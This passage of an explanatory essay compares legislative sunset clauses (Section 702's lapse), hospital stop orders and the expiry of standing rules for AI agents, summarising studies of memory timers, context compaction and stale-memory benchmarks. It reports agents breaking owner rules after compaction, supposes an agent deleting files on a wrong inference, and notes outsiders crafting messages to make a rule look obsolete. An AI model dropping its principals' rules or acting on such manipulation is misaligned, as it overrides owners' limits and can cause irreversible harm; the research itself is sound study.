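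| 5 June | The House's three-year bill | Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up |
| 11 June | About three weeks, to 2 July | Failed in the House, 198–218 |
| 11 June | Other extensions proposed in the Senate | Senator Ron Wyden blocked them |

Only two short-term extensions passed both houses. Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026) reports that House leaders called members back late on a Thursday and lost votes on both longer renewals. Members then agreed to the first extension, for ten days, shortly after two in the morning. About 20 Republicans had joined most Democrats in blocking the 18-month version, which President Trump wanted passed without changes.

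Section 702 has been extended repeatedly, like flood insurance, but its extensions gave members time to write a bill. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes the bill that the House passed on 29 April. It would have required FBI lawyers, instead of supervisors, to approve searches for Americans' information, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence to review every such search monthly. Officials who knowingly broke the rules would have faced criminal penalties.

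By the three tests, the House did much of what real reconsideration requires, since members had evidence of misuse and voted for a changed version of the law. But they could not vote on the law alone, because House leaders attached the bill to an unrelated Senate bill and it also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. When the Senate refused to take it up, seven Republicans voted with the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026).

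People disagree about why the power finally lapsed. Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination* cites reports that Congress was close to a three-year extension until Trump announced that he would put Bill Pulte, a political ally with no intelligence experience, in charge of national intelligence. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, blames the impasse on House Republican leaders' refusal to allow votes on meaningful reforms.

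Both explanations are probably right about different months. The April renewals failed over privacy, so no long-term law was in place by June. The compromise then lost many of its Democratic votes because of the Pulte appointment. But nearly 20 Republicans also voted against the three-week extension, and *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* describes an alliance against the law that includes privacy-minded liberals and Republicans who distrust the intelligence agencies. House leaders brought up the extension under a procedure that required a two-thirds vote, so even a modest number of opponents could have stopped it.

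### What the lapse changed

The lapse has changed very little so far because the court's March 2026 approval is still in effect. According to Banner and Backbone, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a hearing in November that the agencies had seen no substantial decline in the number of foreign communications they collected. He wanted a renewal soon because he feared that internet companies would refuse to cooperate.

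Companies have limited room to refuse surveillance orders after the law behind them lapses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain binding until they expire, and that companies that obey them keep their legal protection. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order to comply. In 2008, the court decided that it could still enforce orders issued under an earlier surveillance law before that law lapsed.

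Congress may have let the deadline pass partly because little would change right away. Members who let flood insurance lapse can expect angry calls within days, while a member who voted against extending Section 702 in June could correctly say that collection would continue until the following March. This made it safer to hold out for reforms, but also removed much of the pressure to agree on any.

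A much harder deadline is 17 March 2027, when the approval is expected to run out. The government would then generally have to ask the court for a separate order for each target. Each application would have to include sworn facts, and the judge would have to find probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. Covering all of them within a year would take about 958 applications a day, so in practice the agencies would have to drop most of them.

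After Section 702 expires, the same activity therefore continues for nine months and then drops abruptly. Texas's winding-down year works the same way. Texas has used that year to rescue agencies, but Congress has so far used its nine months less well.

Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, also looked for a way around the expiry. On 6 June they wrote to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, urging him to have the agencies work out which targets they might lose, look for other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. The first two requests are sensible preparation for a lapse, but the third would let the president replace a power that Congress had declined to renew, much as earlier presidents kept the export rules in force.

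### How much credit do the deadlines deserve?

Some scholars, including Ip and Molloy, regard sunset clauses as a weak safeguard, while others credit them with real reforms. The 1979 Iran emergency and Britain's 26 years of temporary terrorism powers clearly support the sceptics. Section 702 is better evidence for the other view, because Congress has changed the law at a deadline and the FBI now searches for Americans' data far less often.

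When Congress renewed the power in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal procedures for approving these searches into law. The FBI's own figures show how much its practice changed over the period:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The number fell by about 95 percent between 2022 and 2024. It then rose by 34 percent in 2025, which the government's report called a slight increase.

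The 2024 law probably didn't cause most of this fall, because Congress passed it only in April of that year and it made permanent some procedures that the FBI already had. The approaching deadline could still have helped, since an agency that needs votes in two years has a good reason to improve its conduct before the debate. Gersen expected repeated decisions to have this effect on lobbyists. But the FBI was also under pressure from the surveillance court, and nobody can tell from three annual totals how much the deadline and the court each contributed.

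Section 702 in effect had two expiry dates, one set by Congress every few years and one that came up in court each year. The government had to submit its procedures for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting Americans' information. The judges could approve the procedures for up to a year or order the government to fix them. Engadget notes that the court found tens of thousands of improper searches in 2017 and 2018 alone. A later court order, which the Los Angeles Times cites, described FBI officials breaking their own standards when they searched for information on the 2021 attack on the Capitol and the racial justice protests of 2020.

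National emergencies also come up for renewal every year, so how often a power expires can't explain why the two are treated so differently. The court could demand changes from the agencies, and Congress could use its findings in the debate at the next deadline. A president who renews an emergency has no comparable reviewer. A sunset clause is still useful alongside an independent court, because judges can decide only whether the agencies are following the law. They could do that every year under a permanent law, but Congress must choose whether the law should require a warrant, and its members are more likely to face that choice when the power is about to end.

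Members of Congress also need a separate vote on the renewal itself. The bills before them in 2026 included one that would extend Section 702 unchanged and another that would require a warrant before officials search for Americans' communications, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporters of the power now want to avoid a direct choice between them. Senator Mark Warner has said that a renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill, and some members have proposed the annual defence bill. A member who wanted a warrant requirement would then have to vote against the whole defence bill to object. Common Dreams reports that more than two dozen groups have asked Congress to keep the renewal out of any must-pass bill.

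Timing also matters because Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take over in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned officials to settle the matter before then because the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who has fought for a warrant requirement for years, sees the new Congress as an opportunity. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that he has never felt so close to real reform.

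In the strongest reviews of Section 702, someone outside the agencies had documented how officials used the power. Opponents had also written a specific alternative and had enough votes, from both parties, to block a renewal they disliked. The 1979 Iran emergency has an expiry date every November but meets none of these conditions. Without them, a shorter term probably just means signing renewals more often.

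## What do hospital trials of expiring orders show?

Hospital stop orders cut the time patients spend on treatment they no longer need. Researchers haven't shown that these orders work better than a persistent reminder, and have rarely counted the patients whose treatment stopped by mistake.

A hospital order resembles an agent's standing rule more closely than a statute does, because one person gives an instruction and other people carry it out every day until somebody cancels it. Hospitals also issue thousands of similar orders, so researchers can run randomized trials, which are impossible with a surveillance law. In these trials, some patients get an order that expires and others get one that doesn't.

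Most of the research concerns urinary catheters, tubes that drain the bladder. The risk of infection grows the longer catheters stay in, but doctors often forget about them. *Written reminders can reduce the length of time patients have urinary catheters*, from the American government health research agency AHRQ, reports that over a third of attending physicians don't know that their own patients have one.

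### Reminders and stop orders

A reminder alerts a doctor or nurse that the catheter is still in place. If they ignore it, the order continues. A stop order prompts or requires staff to remove the catheter after a set time or when the patient meets clinical criteria, according to *Quality improvement*, guidance from EAUN, a European association of urology nurses. A reminder therefore resembles a review clause, and a stop order with a time limit resembles a sunset clause.

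*Did you remember to remove the patient's urinary catheter*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes a system in which a nurse flagged the chart of every patient who had had a catheter for more than 48 hours. The physician had to sign a page to confirm having reviewed it, and nurses paged those who didn't. The order stayed in effect if the physician did not respond. The trial ran for 16 months and included 5,678 inpatients.

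After the time limit passes, a patient may still have a catheter that no current order covers, because a stop order doesn't remove it. NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital group, added an alert for this case when it introduced expiring orders, according to NewYork-Presbyterian/Columbia's *Executing Strategic Change*. Antibiotic orders are different because the doses stop when the order does.

### A randomised trial in Ontario

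The best-known trial of stop orders, from 2008, involved 692 patients in three Ontario hospitals who had had a catheter for 48 hours or less. One group received usual care, in which a catheter stayed in until somebody ordered its removal. The other group had a prewritten order to remove the catheter if the patient did not meet specified criteria for keeping it.

| Outcome | Result with stop orders | Range consistent with the data |
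|---|---|---|
| Days with an unnecessary catheter | 1.69 fewer per patient | 1.23 to 2.15 fewer |
| All days with a catheter | 1.34 fewer per patient | 0.64 to 2.05 fewer |
| Urinary tract infections | 19.0%, against 20.2% | 34% lower to 33% higher |
| Catheters put back in | 8.6%, against 7.0% | 28% lower to 111% higher |

Stop orders clearly shortened catheter use. They also seem to have cut only unnecessary use, since the whole reduction came from days when the patient had no good reason for a catheter.

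The effect on patients' health is much less certain. Infection rates were nearly the same in both groups, and the trial was too small to rule out either a useful reduction or a harmful increase. According to an editor's note to *Automatic stop orders reduced duration of indwelling urinary catheterisation in hospital*, infection data were available for fewer than 80 percent of the patients.

The researchers concluded that stop orders were safe, which slightly overstates the evidence. Their figures work out to 1,340 fewer catheter days and 16 more reinsertions for every 1,000 patients. That is a good trade if the reinsertion figure is right, but the true risk of reinsertion could be twice as high with stop orders as without them.

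The Ontario order also differed from a sunset clause in that it depended on whether the patient still needed the catheter. A missed deadline alone would not have led staff to remove a useful one. The order was closer to the office agent's instruction to copy Dana on bank messages until the audit ends, except that hospital staff could check for themselves whether the condition held.

### Why other studies found half as many infections

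Reviews that pool many studies show more impressive results. According to HCPLive's *Reminder systems can reduce catheter-associated UTIs*, Meddings and colleagues looked at 118 articles, of which 14 met their criteria, and found that reminders or stop orders reduced catheter use by 2.61 days per patient. Their updated review, *Reducing unnecessary urinary catheter use and other strategies* (2014), pooled 11 studies and found 53 percent fewer infections per 1,000 catheter days. *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, updated in 2022, still cites the 53 percent figure as evidence for both reminders and stop orders.

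Earlier removal probably doesn't explain all of that reduction. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a catheter for seven days, and five infections occur per 1,000 catheter days, for a total of 35. If staff instead remove every catheter after four days and the daily risk stays the same, infections fall to 20, but the rate is still five per 1,000 catheter days. The rate could halve only if the later days were much riskier than the early ones or something else also improved.

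Hospitals often introduced other measures alongside stop orders. In five of the studies in the 2014 review, they also tried to prevent unnecessary catheter insertions. A 2020 review, *Optimising Interventions for Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections (CAUTI)*, found 37 relevant studies, all of which combined several measures. All included education, 22 included training, and 25 offered alternatives to a catheter or recruited staff to promote the effort. A hospital that does all this at once can't tell how much its stop order contributed.

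The evidence that early removal itself helps is better. *Current Approaches on Nurse-Performed Interventions to Prevent Healthcare-Acquired Infections* describes a 2021 review of 99 trials with 12,241 participants, in which shorter catheter use led to fewer infections and less painful urination. The Ontario trial may have shortened catheter use by too few days, in too few patients, for the benefit to be detectable.

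### Do stop orders work better than reminders?

The 2014 review reports separate effects on catheter use for reminders and stop orders, each as a standardised difference. This is the number of days saved divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' catheter times vary. The reduction was 0.37 for stop orders and 1.54 for reminders. If the standard deviation were five days, stop orders would save about two days and reminders nearly eight.

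Reminders had a larger average effect than stop orders, but only the result for stop orders was statistically significant. The estimate for reminders was too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.071), which doesn't mean that reminders don't work. The two groups of studies also took place in different hospitals with different habits, so neither result shows what would happen if one hospital switched from reminders to stop orders.

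A large academic medical centre came close to making that switch. *Reducing indwelling urinary catheter use through staged introduction* describes four phases between 2011 and 2015. The centre first trained staff, then tracked how long each catheter had been in, then added an alert, and finally made orders expire automatically. Reinsertions fell from 3.66 to 3.25 percent, so there was no sign that staff were removing too many catheters. But the last phase also required doctors to consider alternatives and choose an approved reason for the catheter, and any improvement in that phase could have come from those requirements alone.

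A much bigger randomised trial ran at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals from August 2021 to April 2023. Syfrah (2024) reproduces its registry record, which lists 79,369 participants. Catheter orders in one group expired after 48 hours unless somebody acted, while those in the other continued indefinitely. The record, last updated in June 2024, gives no results.

Even this trial can't separate the effect of expiry from that of a reminder, because clinicians in the expiry group also saw an alert and those in the other group did not. If clinicians in the expiry group removed catheters sooner, the alert alone might explain it. Researchers would need a third group whose clinicians saw the same alert but whose orders did not expire.

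A reminder's design can matter as much as its existence. The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals asked doctors to choose one of ten reasons for each catheter, and timed a later alert according to the reason. *Electronic Health Record Alerts Reduced Urinary Tract Infections* explains that the original alert took seven mouse clicks to order a removal, and a redesigned one took two. The study covered 222,475 admissions. Its senior author, Craig Umscheid, said in Infection Control Today's *Electronic Alerts Significantly Reduce Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections* that making an alert easier to use can dramatically increase its effect. The five clicks saved take only a few seconds, so even a little extra effort seems to influence busy people.

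Many prompts still lead to no change. Three hospitals in North Carolina advised doctors who ordered a urine culture to remove or exchange any catheter more than seven days old. *Using clinical decision support to improve urine testing and antibiotic utilization* reports removal in 183 instances, or 8.5 percent. Some of the other patients must have needed their catheters, so this low figure doesn't prove that doctors ignored the advice. Meddings (2013) argued in an editorial that a reminder's success may depend mostly on how physicians and nurses already behave and talk to each other. Prompts are likely to achieve more on wards where nurses already bring up catheter removal.

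### An expired order that came straight back

NewYork-Presbyterian extended automatic expiry to all eligible patients in April 2023, within days of the trial's end. New orders then lasted two days for short-term catheters and three days for chronic ones. A case the hospital later used for teaching shows how a doctor can defeat the deadline.

A patient with heart failure had a catheter because staff needed to measure her urine output frequently. She improved and moved to an ordinary ward, where staff measured it only once a shift. Her order expired on the fourth day, and a clinician reordered the catheter, with the record still giving the original reason, which no longer applied. She then developed discomfort and went home with antibiotics for a catheter infection.

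This was a routine renewal by the tests used for legislatures. The clinician had new evidence that the patient was better, and an external device that also measures output was easily available as an alternative. The slides advised staff to "allow the auto-d/c order to do the work for you", meaning to let the order end. But the order had already expired, and writing a new one took little effort.

The campus's ratio of actual to predicted catheter infections barely fell, from 1.05 in 2022 to 1.03 in the first ten months of 2023, against a target of 0.69. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of expiry, because many orders had already been expiring during the trial and the hospital changed other procedures in 2023. With only two to six infections a month, chance also has a large effect on the ratio.

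### When needed treatment stops

Staff can usually fix the problem if a catheter is removed too early, but stopping an antibiotic too early can let an infection return, and the missed doses may go unnoticed at first. A patient's treatment could end by accident because a doctor was too busy to renew the order, much as the Texas Medical Board nearly closed because a bill failed.

The most relevant evidence comes from newborns, who often receive antibiotics as a precaution. *Stop in Time*, a review of ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotics in newborns, describes a study by Tolia and colleagues in which antibiotic orders in the first week of life ended automatically. Clinicians received no warning and had to write a new order to continue treatment. Infants received less antibiotic, and adverse events did not increase.

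That is reassuring, but the policy relied on infection being rare in a newborn's first days, so most of the treatment that lapsed was unnecessary. Letting orders expire silently would be far more dangerous on a ward where most patients were infected.

Rare harm is also easy to miss. If an accidental stop seriously injured one infant in 1,000, a study of 500 infants would have about a 60 percent chance of finding no such injury.

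Direct counts of unintended stops are scarce. In *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment*, Oliver, Quinn and colleagues (2025) set out to measure length of treatment and hospital stay, readmissions, and infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use. An unintended stop might cause a readmission, but the total number of readmissions wouldn't show which ones had that cause. In *Impact of Required Durations of Therapy for Antibiotic Orders*, Wright, Gillon and colleagues (2023) studied a children's hospital that required a stop date on every antibiotic order, and noted little or no published evidence on the practice.

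Researchers have found it easier to count the opposite mistake, in which an order runs too long. In October 2019, 11.3 percent of infants born after 35 weeks at one newborn unit received unintended extra doses of antibiotics. *Decreasing Antibiotic Use in a Community Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* attributes this partly to poor weekend staffing. At another unit, antibiotics ran too long because staff were slow to cancel them and the software had no automatic stop. The unit made doctors enter an end date by hand, according to *Reduction of unnecessary antibiotic days*.

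These two units show a drawback of orders that persist by default. They don't show that expiry is safer overall, because a hospital that counts extra doses but not missed ones can't detect orders that end too soon.

Expiry dates do at least allow long treatment. A children's hospital in Toronto put a 72-hour stop date on two powerful antibiotics in 2017. In *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy*, Dash, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that the share of courses lasting longer than 72 hours fell from 44 to 38 percent, so most long treatment continued despite the stop date. Doctors may have reconsidered each course carefully or reordered the drug out of habit, and the percentages don't show which.

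### Which rules are like a catheter?

The hospital trials are weak evidence that expiry would make legislators think harder, because a catheter is unusually easy to review. A nurse can see it, the patient may complain about it, and someone who knows the case can often decide in seconds whether it should stay. Reviewing a state agency can take thousands of hours, and many of the people an old regulation harms never meet the officials who review it. Interest groups can also lobby to keep a regulation, a pressure that catheter reviews don't face.

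The hospital trials are better evidence for some of the office agent's rules than for others. The permission to pay a supplier resembles a catheter order, because its owner can review it quickly and grant it again if it lapses by mistake.

Letting the rule against deleting archived files expire is more like stopping an antibiotic while the patient is still infected, because restoring the rule later may not undo the damage. The lack of data on how often drugs were stopped by accident matters most for such rules, because the catheter trials measured a mistake that staff could usually reverse.

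In a hospital, a nurse can also call the doctor if an order ends while the patient clearly still needs treatment. An agent may lack this safeguard. The language models in the STALE test often failed to act on a change even when they recognised it, so an owner can't assume that an agent would alert them when a rule expires but is still needed.

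## How do standing rules for AI agents end today?

Most standing rules that people write for AI agents last until somebody deletes them. Rules that an agent's software picks up on its own may expire after a few weeks without use, or newer information may overwrite them. Rules given in conversation can also disappear by accident when the software shortens a long session to make room. Nobody has to ask the principal whether the rule is still good in any of these cases.

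### Rules that last until somebody deletes them

Like ordinary statutes, instruction files and custom instructions have no end date and stay in force until somebody edits them. They also need upkeep. GitHub advertises Copilot Memory, which lets its coding assistant keep notes between sessions, partly as a way to reduce "regular, manual maintenance" of instruction files.

An agent's model may change more often than its instructions do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 and moved existing conversations to newer ones. In May it gave users 90 days' notice that it would withdraw its o3 model and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. A user's instructions have no such schedule, so a rule written to correct one model's weakness can easily carry over to a model without it. Suppose the office agent's owner once told it to write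 out every step of an addition because an early model made arithmetic mistakes. A later model may add correctly without the instruction, but it will still write out every step in its messages to her.

In August 2026, OpenAI removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" from its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Pre-reasoning models answer without first working through the problem. OpenAI had withdrawn two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from ChatGPT six months earlier. The delay isn't necessarily neglect, because developers could still use both models through OpenAI's programming interface at that point. Still, a company that revises its rules several times a year can keep some that its newest models no longer need.

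Someone who tries to end a stored rule may also do less than they think. The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, warns that if a user asks the agent to forget a Copilot memory stored in the cloud, the agent only marks it down. To delete the memory, the user has to go to GitHub's settings. In May 2026 GitHub (2026) let administrators switch memory off for a whole repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code. Copilot then stops reading and storing facts about that repository, but the existing facts aren't deleted. If an administrator switches memory on again soon afterwards, old facts could presumably come back into use. Similarly, presidents have ended the measures that depended on an emergency but left the emergency itself open.

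### Copilot's 28-day timer

When GitHub (2026) opened Copilot Memory to all paying customers in January, it announced that memories would expire automatically after 28 days. But according to its current documentation, Copilot deletes a memory after 28 days without use, and the count "may reset" each time Copilot successfully checks and uses the memory.

Some of these memories are rules. GitHub (2026) gives the example of a note that a version number must match in three places in a project's code. The note lists the files and includes the reason, which is that mismatched versions can cause failures or subtle bugs. Oxford kept its oath against Henry Symeonis for centuries after people had forgotten what it was for. Storing the reason with a rule takes little effort and helps protect against such forgetting.

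Copilot uses a fact about a repository only if a check of the listed files against the current code shows that the code still supports it. The check for personal preferences is looser. Copilot may store a quotation from the user as evidence, but it then relies on what GitHub calls its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies.

Checking a rule against the current code is better than renewing it with no evidence, and it suits facts about code very well. A build command either matches the current files or doesn't. But the check can't show whether the team still wants a rule. If Copilot remembers that a project writes dates with the day first, it will write new code that way, and that code will then support the memory. The rule will keep passing the check even if the team has preferred another format for months.

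Renewal by use also favours rules that come up often, whether or not they matter. A rule about a report that goes out on the first of each month would expire before nearly every use, since most months are longer than 28 days. Even a rule that applies once a week on average, at random times, has roughly a 60 percent chance of expiring at some point during a year. Any one gap between uses has only about a 2 percent chance of lasting more than 28 days, but a year has about 50 such gaps.

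For Copilot that is usually a small loss, because the agent can often work the fact out again from the code. The same timer would work badly for the office agent's archive. The rule against deleting files matters only when a task would otherwise delete one, which may not happen for months. The timer would therefore remove the rule, even though losing it does permanent damage. Meanwhile, every invoice would renew the permission to pay the supplier, although that is the rule that most needs review.

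### OpenAI's shutdown timer

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) comes closer to a real sunset clause, but for delegated work. A principle added in September 2025 requires an agent to act within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do and spend. The scope also includes a "shutdown timer", a limit after which the agent should stop unless an authorized person renews its permission.

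The timer is meant to stop work from continuing after everyone has stopped watching it. An agent that searches for cheaper suppliers could otherwise keep sending enquiries for weeks after its owner had chosen one. The timer ends the work unless she acts to continue it, much as Jefferson wanted laws to end unless the living renewed them. In Copilot, by contrast, the agent can renew a memory's timer by using the memory, so no person has to act.

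The shutdown timer ends an activity, though, not necessarily the rules behind it. The office agent could stop at the end of each day, start again the next morning and apply the same three-year-old payment permission. Over hundreds of days, the owner would have renewed the agent's authority to work without once looking at the list of suppliers.

The Model Spec also describes intended behaviour rather than a cut-off built into the software. A timer that the model must enforce on itself works only if the model keeps track of it. A program outside the model could withdraw the model's access to the bank account at a set time even if the model lost track. OpenAI's summary of the Spec's August 2026 revision lists no change to the principle.

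### Rules lost when a session gets too long

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches this limit, the software typically asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary omits a rule that existed only in the conversation, the rule lapses without anyone deciding to end it.

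*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after compaction. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and worked through a long series of harmless tasks before getting a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was still in their context. After compaction, they broke it 30 percent of the time on average, and the two worst did so 59 percent of the time.

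Those figures count violations, so they understate how often rules disappear. The agents usually behaved acceptably even when the summary omitted the rule, breaking it in 38 percent of those cases. They never broke it when the summary kept it.

The effect depended heavily on where the rule was. Chen gave three models the same rules in different places and measured how much compaction increased violations:

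| Where the agent got the rule | Rise in violations |
|---|---|
| System message, which the software preserves | 0 points |
| Instruction from the user | 50 points |
| Stored memory | 45 points |
| Result returned by a tool | 33 points |

A system message is the text that a developer places at the start of a session, and many programs keep it intact when they shorten the rest of the session. A rule that an office worker types into the conversation doesn't get that protection.

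Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training and largely follow them without a reminder. Training can't supply a rule particular to one office, such as Chen's test rule requiring approval for purchases over $100. Compaction raised violations of that rule by 43 points. The office agent's $500 limit is the same sort of rule.

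Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30 percent figure is not an estimate for everyday use. Agents broke the rules 28 percent of the time with 15-word summaries and 7 percent of the time when he allowed 300 words. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. One agent broke the rules in 7 percent of cases after its own summaries, but in 53 percent after another model's.

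In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long, more realistic coding tasks, such as rebuilding a program from scratch. The instructions for that task included three rules against cheating, which barred the agent from copying the original program, using the internet or basing its version on the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

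If every summary dropped a third of the remaining rules, almost none would be left after ten summaries. So the first summary seems to cause much of the loss, and a rule that survives it has a fair chance of lasting. Alternatively, some models may reliably keep rules while others lose them, since Salle and colleagues found large differences between models.

They also found that in real sessions between programmers and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A model writing a summary to continue a task has good reason to keep the goal, but an instruction like "Don't touch the archive" contributes nothing to the next step, so it seems unnecessary.

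The loss of a rule is hard for an owner to notice because the work may not suffer. Compacting much earlier and more often made no measurable difference to how well the two models with the largest context windows did the tasks. They could reread their own files to see how far they had got, but a rule stated only in the conversation was not in those files.

Britain nearly lost some of its EU laws this way when it set an end date for them before it had finished counting them. The remedy for agents is simpler. Chen's software set the rules aside and put them back after every summary. This took about 47 tokens, or roughly 35 words, and reduced violations to zero in the main test, though Chen also found situations where a simple version fails. A rule protected this way no longer lapses by accident, but unless somebody also gives it an end date, it stays in force indefinitely, as the instruction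 files do.

### Do models notice when something is out of date?

Fixed dates would matter less if an agent could recognise for itself that a rule no longer made sense. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related ability, which is noticing that a remembered fact is no longer true. The test includes three questions about each scenario, and the scenarios are built around changes that nobody announces. For instance, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg, without ever saying that the cycling has stopped.

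The three questions for that scenario would be:

- Does the user still cycle to work? This asks directly about the old fact.
- Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike? This wrongly assumes the old fact, and a good answer corrects it.
- Can you suggest a commute for this week? This mentions neither the bike nor the leg, so the model has to apply the change unprompted.

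Half the scenarios involve a direct change, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up the electricity for a new flat in Portland. The other half involve a knock-on change, like the broken leg that rules out the bike. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the ordinary models. The table compares it with CUPMem, an experimental memory system that Chao and colleagues built themselves:

| Question | Gemini, direct change | Gemini, knock-on | CUPMem, direct change | CUPMem, knock-on |
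|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Needs the new fact | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

When asked directly, Gemini recognised most of the changes, though it missed nearly a third of those that followed from other changes. When a question assumed the old fact was still true, Gemini usually accepted it. The other models did much worse, with GPT-5.4 answering correctly 15.7 percent of the time overall.

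CUPMem looks for outdated memories as soon as new information arrives and marks them before anyone asks a question. This raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. It helped most with false assumptions and less with practical requests, where Gemini without any special memory system still scored higher.

The scores probably understate what is possible now, since all the models tested date from March 2026 or earlier. Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the answer scored as correct is that the user has moved away. But the user might be on holiday, and a model would lose marks for waiting for better evidence, which many people would consider sensible.

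### When the old version stays beside the new one

An agent can also end a rule by replacing it. According to VS Code's documentation, the agent may mark down an outdated memory and store a corrected one. This works only if the software detects that the two conflict. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested, often had the old entry available when new information came in. But it classified only 3.3 percent of those old entries as needing an update, so old and new versions remained in memory together.

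Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much harm an outdated statement does when it is left beside its replacement. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaced a lower one. With the current fact and three irrelevant statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one irrelevant statement for the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for the smaller model and 87.8 percent for the larger one, and every mistake repeated the outdated fact.

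The models are small and the facts were invented, which may exaggerate the effect. The outdated statement often matched common knowledge, while its replacement contradicted it. In one question, Thomas Kyd replaced Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. A model could pick Beaumarchais because it learned the name in training, even if it tracked the order of the statements correctly.

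Even so, the experiment gives a reason to remove an expired rule from the agent's view, or at least to clearly label it as expired. If an owner adds "ask me about anything over $200" to the bottom of a file that still has the $500 limit near the top, the owner is relying on the agent to follow the newer limit every time.

Removing the old version of a rule completely can leave an agent unable to answer questions about the past. In an October 2026 experiment in *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of handling outdated memories on 100 short cases. Each case had questions about the present, questions about the past and questions that assumed something outdated. One method, which rewrote old memories whenever new information arrived, answered every question about the present correctly but only 42 percent of those about the past, because it had erased the earlier facts. When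 something goes wrong, people need to know which rule applied at the time. If the agent paid a $450 invoice in March, somebody may later need to know whether the limit was $500 then.

PACMI, Wang and colleagues' proposed method, keeps the old text but gives each memory a status, such as active, needing a check or replaced. It also records which memories depend on others. When a hotel sells out, the software marks the note about free rooms as replaced and the recommendation that relied on it as needing a check.

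PACMI correctly answered 97 of the 100 questions that assumed something outdated, while the other methods correctly answered between 28 and 71 percent. Most of the advantage came from a separate step that compares each question with the replaced memories before answering. Without it, PACMI made 50 mistakes instead of three. Following the chain of dependent memories made little clear difference to the answers, perhaps because each case had only six memories and the model had access to nearly all of them.

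The comparison also favors PACMI because Wang and colleagues supplied the links between memories by hand, and they acknowledge that finding the links automatically is an unsolved problem. The link is obvious in the hotel example, but a line in an instruction file such as "pay this supplier without asking" probably doesn't mention the conversation in which somebody vouched for the supplier.

### From outdated facts to outdated rules

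These experiments mainly tested facts, habits and plans, and their results apply only partly to rules, because new evidence can't make a rule false the way it can a fact. "Pay this supplier's invoices under $500" is still a clear instruction even if the supplier has become unreliable. The reason for the rule has changed, but the owner may never have told the agent that reason.

The knock-on changes in STALE are therefore the best guide. To question the payment permission, an agent would have to recognise that news about the supplier affects a rule that doesn't mention it, as the news about the leg affected the bike. Gemini recognised this kind of change 69 percent of the time when asked directly, but nobody asks an agent that question each time an invoice arrives. Someone who asks it to pay "the usual invoice" assumes the rule still holds, and when a question similarly relied on an old fact,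 Gemini corrected it only 14 percent of the time.

Models may be even less likely to question a rule than a fact, because developers train them to follow instructions. In Chen's experiment, no agent broke a rule that was still in its context, even when a user asked for something the rule forbade. This is what an owner wants while the rule is good. It also suggests that an agent will keep obeying an obsolete rule as long as it stays in context, though Chen didn't test obsolete rules.

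An agent that dropped rules whenever it judged them outdated would be worse in some ways. In STALE, a model gets full marks for acting on what it infers. But if the office agent wrongly inferred from a message about a finished project that it could now delete the project's files, the deletion could not be undone. An outsider might also send a message designed to make a rule look obsolete. When an agent suspects that a prohibition like the one against deleting files no longer applies, it should usually ask the owner and keep obeying in the meantime. None of the three tests of outdated memories measured how often a model would do that.

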